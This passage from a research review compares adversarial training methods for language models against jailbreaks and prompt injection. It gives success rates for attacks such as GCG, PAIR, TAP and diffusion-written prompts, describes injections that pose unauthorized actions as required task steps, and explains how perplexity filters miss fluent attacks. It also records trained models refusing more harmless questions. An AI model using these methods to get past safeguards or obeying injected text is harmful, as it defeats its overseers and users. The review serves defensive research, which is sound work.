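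| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 model |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GBDA (another token search) | 62.8% | 0.2% |
| Universal triggers | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

The training did not include GBDA or the universal triggers, yet their success rates fell to almost zero. The untrained-region explanation predicts this drop, but much of it reflects the model learning to refuse. Before the training, Zephyr complied with 65.8% of plain requests, and these two attacks did no better than asking directly.

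In the last column, which gives the results after training, all three kinds of gibberish drew less compliance than the plain request. The difference is largest for requests that refer to an accompanying passage of text. The R2D2 model complied with 48% of these when asked plainly, 0.8% with a GBDA string and none with a universal trigger. The model seems to have learned a general rule of refusing strange text from a fairly small pool of examples, which supports the untrained-region explanation. However, a model could follow such a rule and still respond to the fragments inside the gibberish as before in cases that don't involve refusal.

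These results count against the search-space explanation. GCG's success fell by 64 percentage points and TAP's by 6, so GCG went from leading TAP by 3 points to trailing it by 55. Fluency alone doesn't explain which attacks kept working, though, since AutoDAN and the human jailbreaks also lost most of their success. PAIR and TAP may have kept working because they can rephrase the request, whereas AutoDAN and the human jailbreaks mostly add text around it and leave its wording unchanged.

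The training modestly reduced the model's general performance. On a test of conversation and general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for a standard chat version of the same base model.

### Ordinary wording that training missed

Research before 2026 found that models which refuse a harmful request may answer it when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into a language with little training data. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarial training leaves this weakness in place. The training searches thoroughly for the worst-case change to each request on a fixed list, but the list covers only a small part of the ways people could ask.

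Their remedy uses a diffusion language model, the gap-filling kind that guided Turbal and colleagues' search. Hu and colleagues gave it the opening of a harmful answer and had it write 1,000 prompts that might lead there. From these they kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, and then applied embedding perturbations to them during training. They also proved that this can approximate training on all natural prompts. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size and the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, then

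$$|R_{\text{natural}} - R_{\text{diffusion}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where each $R$ is the average worst-case loss. The difference $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of prompts. With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the two losses can differ by at most 0.1. Nobody knows how large $\varepsilon$ really is, so the theorem explains why a better text generator should help but doesn't guarantee a level of safety.

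The experiments test the two halves of the method separately. The table shows attack success on Llama 3 8B, and its last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions that the model answered. The "scrambled text" attack tries 1,000 versions of a request with shuffled letters, random capitals and altered characters.

| Training | GCG | Scrambled text | Diffusion-written prompts | Harmless questions answered |
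|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 66% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 0% | 88% | 46% |
| Perturbed activations | 9% | 0% | 94% | 44% |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 54% |
| Diffusion-written prompts with perturbed embeddings | 8% | 0% | 32% | 46% |

Training on perturbed embeddings almost eliminated the success of attacks that use strange text, even though the training included no gibberish. This is good evidence that GCG's success in jailbreaks doesn't depend mainly on quirks of particular tokens. But this training hardly helped against new prompts written by the diffusion model. Training only on diffusion-written prompts helped a lot against prompts of the same kind, but very little against scrambled text. MixAT trains on both GCG strings and perturbed embeddings, yet diffusion-written prompts still succeeded on 77% of requests against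 a model trained this way.

Each kind of training mostly protects the model against the kind of input it covers, as the untrained-region explanation predicts. But the untrained region includes readable text, such as questions in the past tense. The model saw many of these questions in pretraining, so they are off-distribution only for the safety training.

The readable attacks are hard to compare because the diffusion attack had 1,024 prompts to try on each request, while PAIR had only 20 rounds. PAIR's success did fall after embedding training, from 30% to 13%. Hu and colleagues also tested their own method with the same kind of prompts it had trained on, so the 32% is weak evidence about other kinds of readable attack. They note that the prompts vary in linguistic quality, and some may not be very fluent.

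Part of the protection comes from the model refusing more often. It answered 66% of the harmless questions before embedding training and 46% after, although its score on a general knowledge test stayed at 64%. On Qwen2.5 14B, the share answered fell from 75% to 54% with perturbed embeddings and to 46% with the full method.

Hu and colleagues conclude that training needs prompts from the natural part of the distribution. One of their experiments supports this less directly than it seems to, because it ranked prompts by how likely they made the harmful answer. It therefore compared effective prompts with ineffective ones, not natural prompts with unnatural ones. At equal helpfulness, a model trained on the 16 highest-ranked prompts per request resisted 78% of diffusion attacks, and one trained on the 16 lowest-ranked resisted 39%. Increasing the number of prompts per request from one to 16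 also cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 22%.

### Readable training that stopped gibberish

An experiment on prompt injection had a different outcome. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore instructions hidden in documents, and every attack in the training was readable. For each example, a language model wrote up to 240 injections over 30 rounds, and training used the most successful one. The goal was for the model to answer a document with an injection exactly as the original model would answer the clean document:

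$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\,\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(\,\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

GCG then succeeded 5.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% when Chen and colleagues used the same training objective with simple template injections instead of optimized ones. Optimizing the readable attacks used in training therefore improved resistance to gibberish the model had never seen.

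The simplest form of the untrained-region explanation doesn't predict this. Ehghaghi and colleagues' results also point in the opposite direction, since the version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training on readable attacks was easier to attack with GCG. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Chen and colleagues' model receives untrusted text under a separate label, so it can learn never to obey anything under that label, whether it is English or gibberish. A model that has to refuse harmful requests gets no such label and has to judge the content.

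Resistance to readable attacks improved too. A genetic search, in which a language model writes and recombines injections, succeeded in 12.3% of cases within 800 attempts, compared with 89.1% against the best earlier defense of this kind. On a set of agent tasks, the same search succeeded in 8.8% of cases against a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Chen and colleagues trained on the saved attacks, 11.3% against GPT-5.5, and 90% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training can therefore also work against attacks in which a language model keeps rewriting the text. PAIR and TAP, which work this way, remained largely effective against R2D2 in 2024, though R2D2 had to resist jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. The difference between GCG's 5.8% and the genetic search's 12.3% doesn't measure the remaining gap, because the two searches use different methods and budgets.

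Embedding perturbations didn't help in this setting. Chen and colleagues tried six versions, each with ten adjustable vectors placed in or after the injection. Simple readable injections succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on plain text. One version also lowered the score on a knowledge test from 46.7% to 25.9%. Chen and colleagues didn't report GCG results for these versions, so the method might still have protected against gibberish, as it did for Hu and colleagues.

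### Do the strings that still work become readable?

Chen and colleagues examined 147 injections that still succeeded against their Qwen model and found that they often resembled social engineering. Many presented an unauthorized action as a step the user's task required. In one, a project's instructions included the claim that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran unrelated code. But these attacks were readable from the start, so we can't tell from them whether training makes an unrestricted token search produce more readable text.

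The only direct measurement found so far comes from very small models. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) trained three-layer models on children's stories. Besides predicting the next token, most of the models were trained to make the gradient at an input position reveal which token belonged there. The idea comes from attack-resistant image classifiers, whose gradients tend to point towards changes that make sense to people.

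The researchers then used GCG to search for nonsense strings that would lead to the same continuation as a real sentence opening. The search succeeded 95.9% of the time on the ordinary model and 82.8% to 89.3% of the time on five of the six modified ones. Under a separate model, Llama 3.2 1B, the successful strings had a perplexity of 17,344 if found on the ordinary model and 8,322 to 12,345 if found on the modified models, compared with about 44 for the real openings.

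Halving the perplexity covers only 6% to 12% of the distance to real text, measured in average surprise per token, and the strings were still gibberish. Attacks on the sixth modified model succeeded only 0.8% of the time, but the few strings that worked had a perplexity of 11,817, so greater resistance didn't go with more readable strings. Gabrielli and colleagues say this model needs further investigation, and its odd gradients may simply have misdirected the search.

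This is a weak test of the non-robust-feature explanation. The models had a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and had seen only simple stories. They hadn't been trained on attacks, and most had become only slightly harder to steer. If fragile patterns remained, there was little reason for the strings to change.

A better experiment would start with an open model of several billion parameters and save copies at intervals during adversarial training. Researchers would run the same token search on every copy, without a fluency penalty, until it reached a fixed token-forcing loss. Otherwise, strings from the later copies might look different only because the search had not got as far. Researchers would then use a separate language model to measure the perplexity of the strings. Repeating the search under a fluency limit would show whether the gap had narrowed.

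Higher fluency alone wouldn't show that the model had come to rely on patterns that people share. If training teaches the model to refuse gibberish prompts, as R2D2 apparently did, the search has to move towards readable text even if fragile patterns still drive the output. The researchers would therefore need to include harmless targets, such as the sentence about the moth, where refusals play no part. They would also need to show people the strings and ask them to pick the target from a list. If the model now relied on shared patterns, people should choose correctly more often for strings from the later copies. If it had only learned to reject gibberish, the strings might read better but be no easier to match to their targets.

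### Rejecting improbable input

A perplexity filter can also block unnatural sequences before they reach the model, but it doesn't change how the model responds to them. Its success therefore doesn't favor any of the four explanations.

A perplexity filter stops almost all ordinary GCG strings. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plain harmful requests, and at most 1% of attacks got through on each of five models. But the filter also rejected an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked the text in windows of ten tokens. With windows, the rate ranged from 2% when ChatGLM scored the text to 16% when Guanaco did.

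These errors matter because attacks are rare. If one message in 10,000 contains an attack string, a filter that wrongly rejects 6% of ordinary messages blocks about 600 of them for every attack it stops. A filter that passes 99.9% of natural text, like the one Boreiko and colleagues built, would block about ten. Token searches can adapt to that filter, though. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defenses, cites work from 2023 that also found many false alarms from filters that used only perplexity.

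These errors are also more common for some kinds of text than others. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report from Google, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so no single threshold suits every topic, but it gives no error rates for them. Text in languages that are rare in the scoring model's training data should have the same problem, but no study found so far reports how often filters reject ordinary messages in different languages.

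Rewriting the input is less drastic than rejecting it. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each message first, GCG's success rate on Vicuna 7B fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. The paraphrases kept the request and dropped the gibberish, but paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary instructions 10% to 15% worse. Another method, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in a message, which takes advantage of the fragility that Cherepanova and Zou measured. According to the survey, it brings GCG's success rate below 1%.

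Perplexity filters don't stop fluent attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes an audit in which a perplexity detector examined 3,000 records of readable jailbreak attempts at five thresholds. It flagged none of them, and 346 of the attempts succeeded.

Fluent attacks can have lower perplexity than genuine text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested documents designed to make a question-answering system give vague, useless answers. On financial questions, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the genuine ones. A randomly chosen planted document had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one only about 20% of the time, so a perplexity filter strict enough to catch the attacks would reject most of the genuine documents first.
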